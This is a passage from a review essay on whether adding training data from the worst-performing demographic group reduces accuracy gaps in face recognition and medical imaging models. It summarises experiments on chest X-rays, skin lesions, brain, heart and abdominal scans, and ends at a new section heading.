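When a company finds low accuracy for one group, it often adds data instead of replacing what it has. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated this with three datasets and three models in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*. They started with people from one racial group and added people in steps, either from the same group or from another. Within each dataset, every person had the same number of photographs. They used AUROC to measure how well the models distinguished pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people.

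Adding data from any group improved results for every group. The group with the worst initial results gained most from its own data. But adding Caucasian faces from BUPT-BalancedFace widened the largest gap between groups, even when the initial training set had none, because that group already had the best results.

These experiments support collecting data from the group on which a model performs worst, but not necessarily from the one for which the task is harder. The initial training set contained only one group, so the model could do badly on another group simply because that group was absent. Since the training sets grew, the results do not show whether the gain would be worth removing people in another group from the training set.

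The most useful source of training data also differed between the datasets. In VMER, which has 108 photographs per person, each group gained most from its own data. In BUPT-BalancedFace, Asian and Indian faces gained more from African or Caucasian data. Hong and colleagues got the same ordering when they controlled for face size in the picture, so face size alone does not explain the result. They could not rule out lighting, pose or other differences. The VMER test covered only 24 people per group, so its results are less certain.

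### Recent comparisons

*Frequency Matters* (2025), a study of how image detail affects bias, reports a more extreme version of these experiments, in which models were trained on BUPT-BalancedFace with one group left out entirely. Without African faces in the training set, accuracy on African pairs fell from 92.9 to 80.3 percent. Leaving out Caucasian faces was the only omission that made accuracy more equal across the four groups, and it did so by greatly reducing accuracy on Caucasian faces.

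Three studies from 2026 compare whole datasets, so the number or type of photographs changes along with the demographic mix. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* compares BUPT-BalancedFace with a larger, unbalanced dataset from the same source. Training on the larger one generally raised the share of same-person pairs recognized on one test set but lowered it on another. In *DenseFace*, training on large, skewed datasets produced differences between racial groups similar to or smaller than those from training on BUPT-BalancedFace. The size of these datasets may have made up for their skew.

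*SynthFaces* (2026) tests a balanced training set of artificial faces. On four of five standard tests, error rates were more even across racial groups than with the other training sets compared, but overall accuracy was lower. Artificial faces differ from photographs in many ways, so the balanced mix may not have caused either result.

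## Experiments with chest X-rays

Researchers can vary the training mix of chest X-rays as they do with face photographs, but the labels are less reliable. Most of the experiments use one of two public collections, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Stanford (CheXpert). In both, a computer program extracted the disease labels from doctors' written reports.

### Five mixes of women and men

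Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 diseases in the NIH collection, which contains 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training images. The training sets were all the same size, and each disease was equally common in the images of women and men, so changing the proportion of women did not change how common each disease was. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and found the same pattern on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

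Leaving one sex out of the training set consistently lowered the AUROC for that sex. When a sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUROC over all diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced mix. But increasing its share from half of the images to all of them did not significantly improve its AUROC.

Each sex's learning curve was steep at first and nearly flat by the time that sex supplied half of the data. Raising the share of women from 50 to 75 percent would measurably worsen the model's performance for men and probably do little for women. This is a good argument for a balanced mix, at least when performance is averaged over 14 diseases and the dataset has tens of thousands of images. The result may differ for individual diseases or for a smaller dataset, in which half of the images might be too few for either sex's curve to flatten.

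### Diseases on which women did worse under every mix

Petersen and colleagues point out that results for collapsed lung and thickening of the membrane around the lungs were worse for women even when the training data came only from women. They add that no disease clearly showed the reverse. Women's share of the training data therefore cannot fully explain their worse results.

The gap between men and women was smaller after training only on images of women than after training on a balanced mix. The additional images of women did not significantly improve women's results on average, so the gap was probably smaller mainly because men's results got worse.

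Petersen and colleagues think the result illustrates that irreducible error can differ between groups, but it has other possible explanations. The learning curve for women might still be falling, but too slowly for these training sets to show it. The test labels for women might contain more mistakes than those for men. Or the women and men with collapsed lungs in this collection might differ in something besides sex, such as how far the disease had advanced. Only a learning curve that is still falling would be a reason to collect more images of women.

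### A best mix of 60 percent women

Claucich and colleagues used CheXpert and varied the mix in finer steps of 10 points. They merged six labels, including pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, into one category, lung opacity. They kept one image per patient and started with equal numbers of women and men with and without an opacity.

With a balanced mix of training data, accuracy was lower for women, but the researchers describe the difference as not very significant. The best mix was 60 percent women, which gave a smaller accuracy gap than the balanced mix for single networks and for ensembles of every size. A single network trained on this mix was still less accurate for women, but ensembles helped women more than men. The gap was smallest with three networks, and larger ensembles were more accurate for women than for men. For an ensemble of 20, the gap would therefore probably have closed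 somewhere between 50 and 60 percent women.

A one-step shift from an already tiny gap is weak evidence against a balanced mix. Suppose a model truly performs equally well for both sexes under a balanced mix, and each 10-point step changes the difference in performance by half a point. If chance typically moves each measured difference by a full point, the balanced mix will have the smallest measured gap of the three middle mixes only 37 percent of the time.

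These numbers are invented. Claucich and colleagues reduced chance variation by training 100 networks per mix, but that does not remove the variation that comes from having a limited number of test patients. If the women in the test set happen to be slightly harder cases, this will affect every mix tested on them, and training on slightly more women will seem to correct it. The result fits the argument for giving the harder group more data, but it is also compatible with a balanced mix being best for new patients.

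### Is breast tissue the cause?

Breast tissue is one suspected cause of models' worse results in women, and it also hinders human radiologists. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the shadow of breast tissue can hide an opacity or confuse radiologists, who often examine the lower lungs less effectively in women. If breast tissue were the main cause of the gap, the gap should appear in every collection of X-rays.

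Weng and colleagues used both the NIH collection and CheXpert to train separate classifiers for each disease. The training sets contained 0, 50 or 100 percent women, and the test sets always contained equal numbers of women and men. The researchers used only one image per patient because some patients had as many as 184 and could have dominated the training.

For most combinations of disease and collection, the sex in the majority in the training data did not always do better, which suggests that the training mix alone did not cause the gaps. For collapsed lung, men did better under all three mixes on the NIH images. The gap was reversed in the other collection, CheXpert, and cropping out the breasts did not close it.

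Weng and colleagues also trained classifiers for collapsed lung on one collection and tested them on the other, with 50 percent women in training. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection had supplied the training images, so the gap depended more on the test images than on the training set. A developer who tested only on NIH images would have concluded that the task was harder for women and might have added more of them to the training set, even though the same classifier showed no large gap on CheXpert.

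### Chest drains

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely cause in a follow-up study, *Slicing Through Bias*. They grouped similar images and looked at the groups on which a classifier did best and worst. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. The classifier gave higher scores to images with a drain, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. It had apparently learned to recognize the treatment as well as the disease.

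Drains were not equally common in women and men:

| Collection | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | With collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | Without collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These differences could explain why the gap reversed. In the NIH collection, men with the disease more often had a drain, which made them easier to detect. In CheXpert, men without the disease more often had one, which led to more false alarms. (For NIH patients without a collapsed lung, there were no drain labels.)

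To test whether chest drains explain the gap in AUROC between women and men, Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both groups in a CheXpert test set. The gap had been significant before (p < 0.001) and no longer was (p > 0.1). However, people without medical training supplied some of the drain labels, and the sexes also differed in their other illnesses, so drains may not explain the whole gap.

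The researchers found a similar pattern for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. This time the misleading feature was heart monitor wires. Among images without the disease, wires appeared in 95 percent of a sample from the group on which the classifier did worst and 10 percent of a sample from the group on which it did best.

More images of women would not have solved either problem. A developer could instead make drains equally common in training images with and without a collapsed lung, so that a drain no longer helps predict the label. The resulting model would also be more useful to doctors, who already know about a collapsed lung that is being treated with a drain.

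### Eleven mixes for COVID-19

*Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) compared eleven sex ratios, from all women to all men. The networks had to distinguish COVID-19 patients from people without a lung condition, from patients with other kinds of pneumonia, or from a mixture of the two. Each experiment used 700 images of COVID-19 patients and 700 other images. Average accuracy was between 97.0 and 98.9 percent for every task and ratio, and repeating an experiment with the same ratio often changed the result by about a percentage point. The researchers concluded that the sex ratio did not bias the system.

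The design can't really support this conclusion. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues changed the mix only among the COVID-19 patients, while women always made up half of the other patients. When all COVID-19 patients in the training set were women, a network could have treated being male as evidence against COVID-19. The researchers also reported a single accuracy for women and men together, which can hide a drop in accuracy for one sex.

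All the COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group, and all the others came from a different collection. A network could therefore have been mostly correct just by recognizing an image's source, which is probably as easy for women's images as for men's. High accuracy under every training mix would then be weak evidence about how hard it is to see COVID-19 in either sex.

Age mattered more. Networks trained on a single age range did better on patients close to that age than on others, although accuracy mostly stayed above 90 percent. But the amount of data also varied widely between age ranges. The comparison with other kinds of pneumonia included 1,215 images of COVID-19 patients in their sixties and only 58 of those aged 80 or over.

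### Wrong labels in the test set

All of these experiments compare a model's answers with labels that may be wrong. When a radiologist checked labels in the study by Zhang and colleagues, "no finding" labels (no sign of disease) were least accurate for patients over 80, but their accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group. The classifiers also did much worse on older patients, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may partly explain this.

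Wrong test labels can create such a gap on their own. Suppose a classifier works equally well at every age and gives a random healthy patient a higher "no finding" score than a random sick patient 90 percent of the time. Its true AUROC is then 0.90. If a "no finding" label is wrong, the test compares two sick patients, and each is equally likely to have the higher score. So, if all the disease labels are right,

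measured AUROC = share of correct "no finding" labels × 0.90 + share of wrong ones × 0.50

If 75 percent of these labels are right for younger patients and 50 percent for older ones, the measured AUROC is 0.80 for the younger group and 0.70 for the older. A developer would see a gap of 0.10 when the true gap is zero. The example assumes that wrong labels are equally likely for all sick patients. In practice, the program may miss mild disease more often, and then the measured AUROC would fall less.

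One source of these errors is the phrase "no change from previous". In a report on a patient who has been ill for weeks, it means the disease is still there, but the program tends to label the image "no finding". Weng and colleagues therefore preferred images with a disease label when they chose one per patient. Test performance was considerably better than with randomly chosen images. The improvement was larger on the NIH collection, which suggests that NIH contains more wrong labels than CheXpert.

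*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model can do well against flawed labels and then fail when doctors judge it against the consensus of radiologists. Some collections have expert labels, but often for fewer than 1,000 images, which is too few to measure a small gap between groups. With 500 women and 500 men and an accuracy of about 85 percent, chance alone typically moves the difference between the sexes by more than 2 percentage points.

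### How often radiologists disagree

Claucich and colleagues would have liked to measure difficulty by how often experts get a case wrong. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, came close to this with a CheXpert test set that eight radiologists had labeled. A radiologist disagreed with the majority 9.3 percent of the time for men and 9.6 percent for women. When patients were split at age 70, the difference was slightly larger, with 8.8 percent for the younger group and 10.0 percent for the older one.

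By this measure, chest X-rays of women and men are about equally hard to read. Mottez and colleagues conclude that label noise is probably not a major reason for the gaps in their own model, which were larger for age and race than for sex. However, they measured disagreement among eight radiologists, which misses any error that all eight make. For example, breast tissue could hide a shadow from all of them. The measure also doesn't detect mistakes by the program that supplied the training labels.

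*CLARiTy* (2025) supports the view that women are not the harder group for chest X-rays in general. Its classifier's average AUROC over all diseases on the official NIH test set was 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women, and the difference was even smaller with sharper images. Individual diseases could still have larger gaps in opposite directions that offset each other in the average.

Results were worst for patients under 40, with an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.798 for those aged 75 or over. When Zhang and colleagues tested the recognition of images without any disease, results were worst for the oldest patients. A developer who wanted to use more training data from the harder age group would have to choose a different group for each task.

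### Gaps that arise at the decision threshold

Even when all labels are correct, a model can separate sick from healthy patients equally well in two groups and still have a higher error rate in one of them. A classifier gives each patient a score and flags the patient as sick if the score is above a threshold the developer sets. Error rates depend on that threshold, unlike AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate sick from healthy patients across all thresholds.

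Suppose healthy patients in group A have an average score of 0 and sick ones an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is half a point lower. The developer chooses a threshold of 1.16, which detects 80 percent of the sick patients in group A.

| | Group A, threshold 1.16 | Group B, threshold 1.16 | Group B, threshold 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
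| Sick patients flagged | 80% | 63% | 80% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Accuracy if half of the patients are sick | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of the patients are sick | 87% | 92% | 87% |

With the shared threshold, the model misses more sick patients in group B but raises fewer false alarms there. Group B has lower accuracy if half of the patients are sick and higher accuracy if only a tenth are. Under the usual definition, which group counts as harder therefore depends on how common the disease is in the test set.

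Lowering the threshold for group B by half a point makes the error rates equal. It requires no new images or retraining and does not affect group A. More training data from group B might also raise its scores, but the developer could not easily predict by how much, and in a training set of fixed size, the added data would replace samples from group A. Petersen and colleagues leave true and false positive rates out of their analysis of performance gaps because a developer can easily trade one for the other.

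In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays, to see how common such gaps are. Each chest X-ray model combined one of nine existing image networks with a simple classifier for one of 13 findings. The researchers used one threshold for all patient groups, set to detect 80 percent of positive cases in separate data.

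None of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC within either of the two US hospitals that had recorded patients' race. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and in 54 at the other. Across models, the median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

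Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as in the example. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the median false alarm rate was 13 percent for Hispanic patients and 28 percent for white patients. The models detected 50 percent of findings in the Hispanic patients and 70 percent in the white patients. Studies of single models had found similar patterns. For example, *meval* (2025) reports that the share of diseased patients whom a model wrongly labels "no finding" differs by race.

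When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals' data, the race gap in AUROC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. The hospitals contributed very different numbers of patients from each racial group, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

Balancing the image network's training data by race did not remove the differences in false alarms. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 points for networks trained on equal numbers from each racial category, 8.9 points for those trained on the original mix, and 9.3 points for a network with random weights. But the final classifier always learned from the same unbalanced data, so the experiment does not show what balancing that data would do.

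The results also do not show that AUROC is equal across racial groups. To check their test, Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to one group's scores. The test detected the resulting AUROC gap in 64 percent of cases when the typical gap was 0.078, and in 25 percent when it was 0.042. The test could therefore have missed real gaps of several points.

Using a separate threshold for each group can be the wrong response when a disease is rarer in one group. Lower scores for that group may correctly reflect lower risk, and separate thresholds would then treat patients with the same risk differently. Zhang and colleagues found different error rates for Black and white patients, but no significant difference in AUROC or in how well predicted risk matched actual risk. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, but they cite a study by Lotter that narrowed a racial gap in missed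 diagnoses by using different thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. This method does not require knowing a patient's race.

The threshold can't explain the sex gaps that Larrazabal et al. and Weng et al. found, because they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It could explain part of the small gap that Claucich et al. found on CheXpert, because they measured accuracy. Lotfinia et al. found that AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of five sources of chest X-rays, mostly for enlarged hearts, which the models detected better in women.

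Within hospitals, however, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so adjusting the threshold would not be enough. A larger share of the training data might help the age group with the lowest AUROC, but a developer should first check whether that group's test labels are worse.

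## Experiments with skin images and with brain, heart and abdominal scans

Labels are often more reliable for skin images than for chest X-rays, because doctors can biopsy a suspicious lesion, which usually settles whether it is cancerous. In the heart and abdominal studies, the task is segmentation (outlining an organ in the image), and experts draw the reference outlines by hand. Wrong labels are therefore less of a concern in most of these experiments, but many of the training sets are tiny.

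### Skin lesions in women and men

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The images came from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. Women supplied 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 or 100 percent of the training images. Every training set had about 3,500 images, half of them showing malignant lesions, and the test set had equal numbers of women and men.

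When women made up 25 percent or less of the training set, the standard network's AUROC was higher for men. At 50 to 95 percent women, it was about the same for both sexes, and it was higher for women only when the training set contained no men. Overall AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

With a balanced mix, the task was equally hard for both sexes, so there was no gap to correct by using more images of one sex. But the sexes needed different amounts of data. Results for men were as good as for women when men supplied only about 180 images, but results for women were worse than for men when women supplied about 880. A developer who can't get a balanced set of such images would therefore do better with too many women than with too many men.

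The 2026 study has no significance tests, because each experiment had only five repetitions. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, ran such tests on five of the mixes and found no significant difference between the sexes at 50 or 75 percent women. But in that earlier version, the balanced training set had twice as many images as the all-male one.

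The mix of men and women in the training data mattered less when the test images came from a different source. On an Italian collection of dermatoscope images, AUROC was considerably lower for both sexes, but it differed much less between them across the mixes. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a test that found no significant difference between the sexes for a commercial network developed with more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. With that many images, there may have been enough of women that adding more would have improved performance little.

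### Skin lesions in older patients

The 2026 study also divided patients into five age brackets, from 50 or under to 81 or over, and compared three mixes. AUROC generally fell with age under all three, so older patients were the harder group. The differences were smallest with the mix that favored older patients, which looks like a success for giving the harder group more data. But the training sets also differed in size:

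| Mix | Training images | Aged 50 or under | Aged 81 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly younger | 4,740 | 1,660 | 240 |
| Balanced | 4,120 | 820 | 820 |
| Mostly older | 2,348 | 120 | 820 |

(The last two columns are rounded and follow from each bracket's share.)

The mix that favored older patients raised the oldest patients' share only by including far fewer younger patients, whose results got slightly worse. It had no more images of the oldest patients than the balanced mix, so the experiment can't show whether adding new images of older patients would improve their results.

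Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. Part of the gap between age groups may also come from how they divided patients into age brackets. In the youngest bracket, the malignant lesions came mostly from patients close to 50, while the benign ones came from patients of all ages up to 50. A network could do well there just by recognizing older skin. Most of the other brackets span only ten years, so recognizing older skin would help less in them.

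### More data or better data for darker skin

Skin classifiers also tend to do worse on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled earlier results, reports a difference of 0.07 in AUROC.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three existing classifiers on 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Of these, 208 show light skin, 207 show dark skin and 241 show skin tones in between. The researchers matched the light-skin and dark-skin photographs by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could.

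All three classifiers did worse on dark skin. The researchers could train two of them further, DeepDerm and one trained on the public HAM10000 collection. They used about 390 of the new images for this fine-tuning, tested on held-out images, and repeated the process with 20 random splits.

| Classifier | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
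| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The AUROC gap closed, and neither group did worse. Only about 125 of the new training images showed dark skin, and about as many showed light skin, so the harder group did not need a larger share of the new data. Three training methods meant to reduce such gaps did not help when the researchers applied them to DeepDerm's original data. With the best of them, AUROC was 0.63 on light skin and still 0.50 on dark skin.

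Extra images of dark skin probably don't explain all of the improvement, because DeepDerm also improved by 0.11 on light skin. The new images differed in other ways that may have helped. They included rare diseases, all of their labels came from biopsies, and they came from the same clinics as the test images.

Better labels can't be the whole explanation either. Biopsies had already confirmed every malignant lesion in HAM10000, yet the network trained on it had the largest gap of the three. But HAM10000 contains only dermatoscope images, and the new images were ordinary clinical photographs. For this network, the type of image and the range of skin tones probably mattered more than the labels. To separate these causes, researchers could fine-tune on images of light skin alone, or on the same photographs with less reliable labels.

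Daneshjou and colleagues measured how unreliable such labels can be. Three dermatologists judged every photograph without knowing the biopsy result. By majority vote, they recognized 84 percent of the malignant lesions on light skin but only 40 percent of those on dark skin. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives 72 and 59 percent, which don't fit the reported significance test.) They also mistook 40 percent of the benign lesions on light skin and 21 percent of those on dark skin for malignant ones.

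Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of photographs whose labels have these error rates, and the rates are the same for every lesion on a given skin tone. On dark skin, even a kind of lesion that is always malignant is labeled malignant only 40 percent of the time. A model that predicts the most common label for each kind of lesion would therefore classify every lesion on dark skin as benign, however many images it was trained on. On light skin, it would predict malignancy whenever the true chance of cancer was above 23 percent.

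The model's scores could still rank lesions on dark skin correctly, because malignant lesions get the label "malignant" more often than benign ones do (40 percent against 21). A lower threshold for dark skin would then catch some of the missed cancers, but biopsies would correct the labels. Petersen and colleagues cite the fine-tuning result as an example of how better data can help beyond what more data achieves.

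The same distinction matters for *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, which compared a model for lighter skin with one for darker skin. Both were trained on the same number of images of two skin cancers, and the model for darker skin did worse. The paper concludes that developers need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to get equal results. This is true only if error on darker skin is still falling as images are added and can reach the level for lighter skin. The paper also suggests that diseased areas may stand out less from darker skin, in which case better photographs might help more than additional ones.

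### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. The scans came from ADNI, a large study of the disease. Women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the 379 people available for training and tuning, and the share of people with the disease was always 34 percent.

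The researchers tested the networks on other Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and also on people with mild cognitive impairment, where the task was to identify those who would develop Alzheimer's within five years. In the test on people with mild cognitive impairment, accuracy rose significantly for both sexes as the share of women in the training data increased. AUROC also rose significantly for men, even though they supplied less of the data. No trend was significant in the test on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people.

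Results were generally better for women, so men were the harder group. Giving men more than half of the data would probably have made the network slightly worse for both sexes. One possible explanation is that the same rule applies to both sexes and the examples from women are cleaner.

The researchers suggest that doctors may diagnose women at a different stage of the disease than men, but the evidence they cite conflicts. Women's brains deteriorate faster once doctors suspect the disease, which should make their scans easier to classify. But women may also have stronger symptoms than men with the same amount of brain damage. Doctors would then diagnose women with less damage, which should make their scans harder to classify.

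A much simpler model, a logistic regression, did better than the network, and the share of women had no significant effect on its performance. The regression's four inputs were age, the volume inside the skull and the volumes of two brain regions that the disease affects. It has so few parameters that a few hundred people of either sex were probably enough to estimate them.

Age had a more familiar effect. The researchers varied the share of training data from people aged 73 or under and found a clear trend with both the network and the logistic regression. Accuracy for younger people was 7 to 8 points higher when all of the training data came from them than when none did. Results for older people tended to fall as the share of younger people rose. Women and men may therefore share a rule in these scans more than younger and older people do.

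In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) used the same collection and found a larger gap between the sexes. They selected 432 people, half women and half men, with similar ages in both groups, and trained 50 networks on different splits of the data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was 87.6 percent for women and 79.1 percent for men. AUROC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men.

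The networks detected 84 percent of the women with the disease and 71 percent of the men. The dataset had only 63 patients of each sex, so chance alone would typically move this difference by about 7 points. Women and men with the disease had similar scores on most clinical tests, so severity does not seem to be the cause. Klingenberg and colleagues found more variation among men in the brain regions the networks relied on, so the disease may look less uniform in men.

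Even if it does, men may not need more data. Klingenberg and colleagues tried only the balanced mix, but the 2022 study varied the mix on scans from the same collection and found no sign that a larger share of men helped men. Together, the two studies are direct evidence against always favoring the group for which the task is harder. However, they are not independent, since they share many patients, and the trends in the 2022 study were weak.

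Training on more people of both sexes would probably have improved accuracy, even though swapping women for men did not. When Klingenberg and colleagues halved the training set and kept it balanced, accuracy dropped sharply, so the learning curves were still steep.

### Race in heart scans

Studies of heart scans measure accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline of an area with an expert's. The score is twice the area inside both outlines divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 100 percent if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

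In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) trained a network called nnU-Net on MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network learned to outline two chambers of the heart and the muscle around one of them. About 80 percent of the people in the training set were white, and the network did best on white people. The researchers then compared two ways of balancing six racial groups.

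| Training | White | Black | Asian | Average of six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,723 people, as collected | 93.5 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| 417 people, equal numbers | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| 4,723 people, equal shares of each batch | 90.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.2 |

(A batch is the small set of images that a network processes at a time. The scores for white people in the last two rows follow from the averages.)

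Removing people from the training data until the groups were the same size made the scores nearly equal, but lowered them for every group. Showing the network the smaller groups more often kept all the data and worked much better. It raised the score for Black people by 7.2 points and lowered the score for white people by 2.6.

White people had the lowest score of the six groups in both balanced versions, so their scans seem to be harder to segment. They had looked easier in the first network's results because that network was trained mostly on scans of white people. A developer who took low accuracy in an unbalanced dataset as a sign of difficulty would have picked the wrong group as the harder one.

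Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, varied the racial mix of training sets of 176 people, combining Black and white people in one experiment and Asian and white people in another. Half of each group were women. The table gives median Dice scores for four of the five mixes.

| Black or Asian share | Black | White (with Black) | Asian | White (with Asian) |
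|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| 25% | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 94.4 |
| 50% | 96.4 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| 100% | 97.0 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 91.3 |

With the balanced mix, the task was again harder for white people. Raising their share from 50 to 75 percent nearly closed the gap with Black people and narrowed the gap with Asian people, but mostly by making results worse for the other group. Results worsened by 0.8 points for Black people and 1.7 for Asian people, while results for white people improved by 0.2 points in one experiment and didn't change in the other.

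The overall score was highest when 75 percent of the people in the training set were Black or Asian, the easier group. The ideal mix for the accuracy gap instead favored white people, the harder group. This fits the learning-curve argument for cases where the harder group has the flatter curve, since doubling the number of white people from 88 to 176 barely changed their score.

Lee and colleagues suggest that white people's hearts vary more in shape. If that were the main difficulty, more scans of white people should have helped. The score may instead be limited by something that more scans do not change, such as image quality or inconsistent outlines by the experts.

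Increasing the share of Black people in the training set from zero to 25 percent, or 44 people, raised the score for Black people by 3.2 points without lowering the score for white people. A group that is nearly absent can gain a lot from more data even if its scans are easy. Nearly absent groups are common. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), for example, the main training set from UK Biobank has 15 Black and 4,221 white people.

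It is less clear how much these differences matter to patients. Doctors use the outlines to calculate the volume of the heart's chambers and the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. In the 2022 study, errors in these measurements showed no clear trend as the racial mix changed.

### Sex in heart scans

The share of women mattered much less. In the 2021 study, average scores were 87.1 for women and 87.0 for men. In the 2022 study, scores did not differ significantly between the sexes under any of the five training mixes, which ranged from all men to all women.

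Both studies used nnU-Net. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) compared it with three other networks, all of which did worse on women when trained on a balanced mix. With that mix, white people's scans were still harder to segment than Black people's for all four networks. The table shows median Dice scores for women and men.

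| Network | Women, 50% women in training | Men, 50% women in training | Women, 75% women in training | Men, 75% women in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| U-Net | 83.1 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 86.7 |
| Swin-Unet | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 91.4 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 92.0 |

Lee and colleagues report equal accuracy for Swin-Unet and DeepLabv3+ at 75 percent women, meaning that the difference was no longer significant. But with DeepLabv3+, the difference between the medians grew from 0.7 to 1.0 points. The test set had only 84 people, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

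U-Net's score for women rose 1.1 points when their share of the training data rose to 75 percent. But the gap between women and men was just as small with 25 percent women as with 75, so the gain may be due to chance. Using a better network would help women far more than changing the mix. With balanced data, nnU-Net scored 9.6 points higher than U-Net for women and had no gap between women and men.

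### Abdominal scans from one group at a time

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, tested only training sets drawn entirely from one group. They compared networks trained on women with networks trained on men, and networks trained on people under 50 with networks trained on people over 70, using equally large training sets in each comparison. The networks outlined the kidneys, liver and pancreas in computed tomography (CT) scans from two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS.

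In TotalSegmentator, Dice scores for men's kidneys were about 6 percent lower after training on women than after training on men. Scores for women's kidneys were also higher after training on men, by 2.5 to 3.6 percent. In AMOS, training on men rather than women significantly raised scores for women's left kidneys, by 1.3 percent, but made little difference for men's kidneys. In both collections, scores for the left kidneys of people under 50 were higher after training on people over 70.

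Čevora and colleagues think the variety of organs in the training set may matter more than which group they come from. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 milliliters for men and 69 for women. A network trained on both small and large kidneys may outline anyone's kidneys better. Training sets with more varied organ volumes tended to give better results, especially in TotalSegmentator, but the training sets were few and may have differed in other ways.

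The experiment includes no mixed training sets, so it does not identify an ideal mix or show for which sex the task would be harder under a balanced one. It does show that a group can get worse results when all the training data comes from that group. Čevora and colleagues recommend that developers measure variety in the images themselves, for example in the shape and texture of organs, instead of only matching patients by age and sex.

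### Results by study

| Study | Images and groups | Harder group | Best mix found | Did it favor the harder group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raumanns and colleagues | Skin, sex | Neither | 50 to 95% women (gap) | No harder group |
| Raumanns and colleagues | Skin, age | Older people | Mostly older (gap) | Yes, but without more images of the oldest |
| Daneshjou and colleagues | Skin, color | Darker skin | Only near-equal numbers tried | Not tested |
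| Petersen and colleagues | Brain, sex | Men | More women (accuracy for both sexes) | No |
| Klingenberg and colleagues | Brain, sex | Men | Only balanced mix tried | Not tested |
| Puyol-Antón and colleagues | Heart, race | White people | Equal shares of each batch (average score) | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Heart, race | White people | 75% white (gap); 75% Black or Asian (overall score) | Yes for the gap, no for the overall score |
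| Lee and colleagues | Heart, sex, four networks | Women in three networks | 25, 75 or 100% women, depending on the network (gap) | In two of the three |
| Čevora and colleagues | Abdomen, sex | Unknown | Men alone beat women alone for kidneys in one collection | Unknown |

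## How much the mix matters: evidence from how models separate groups

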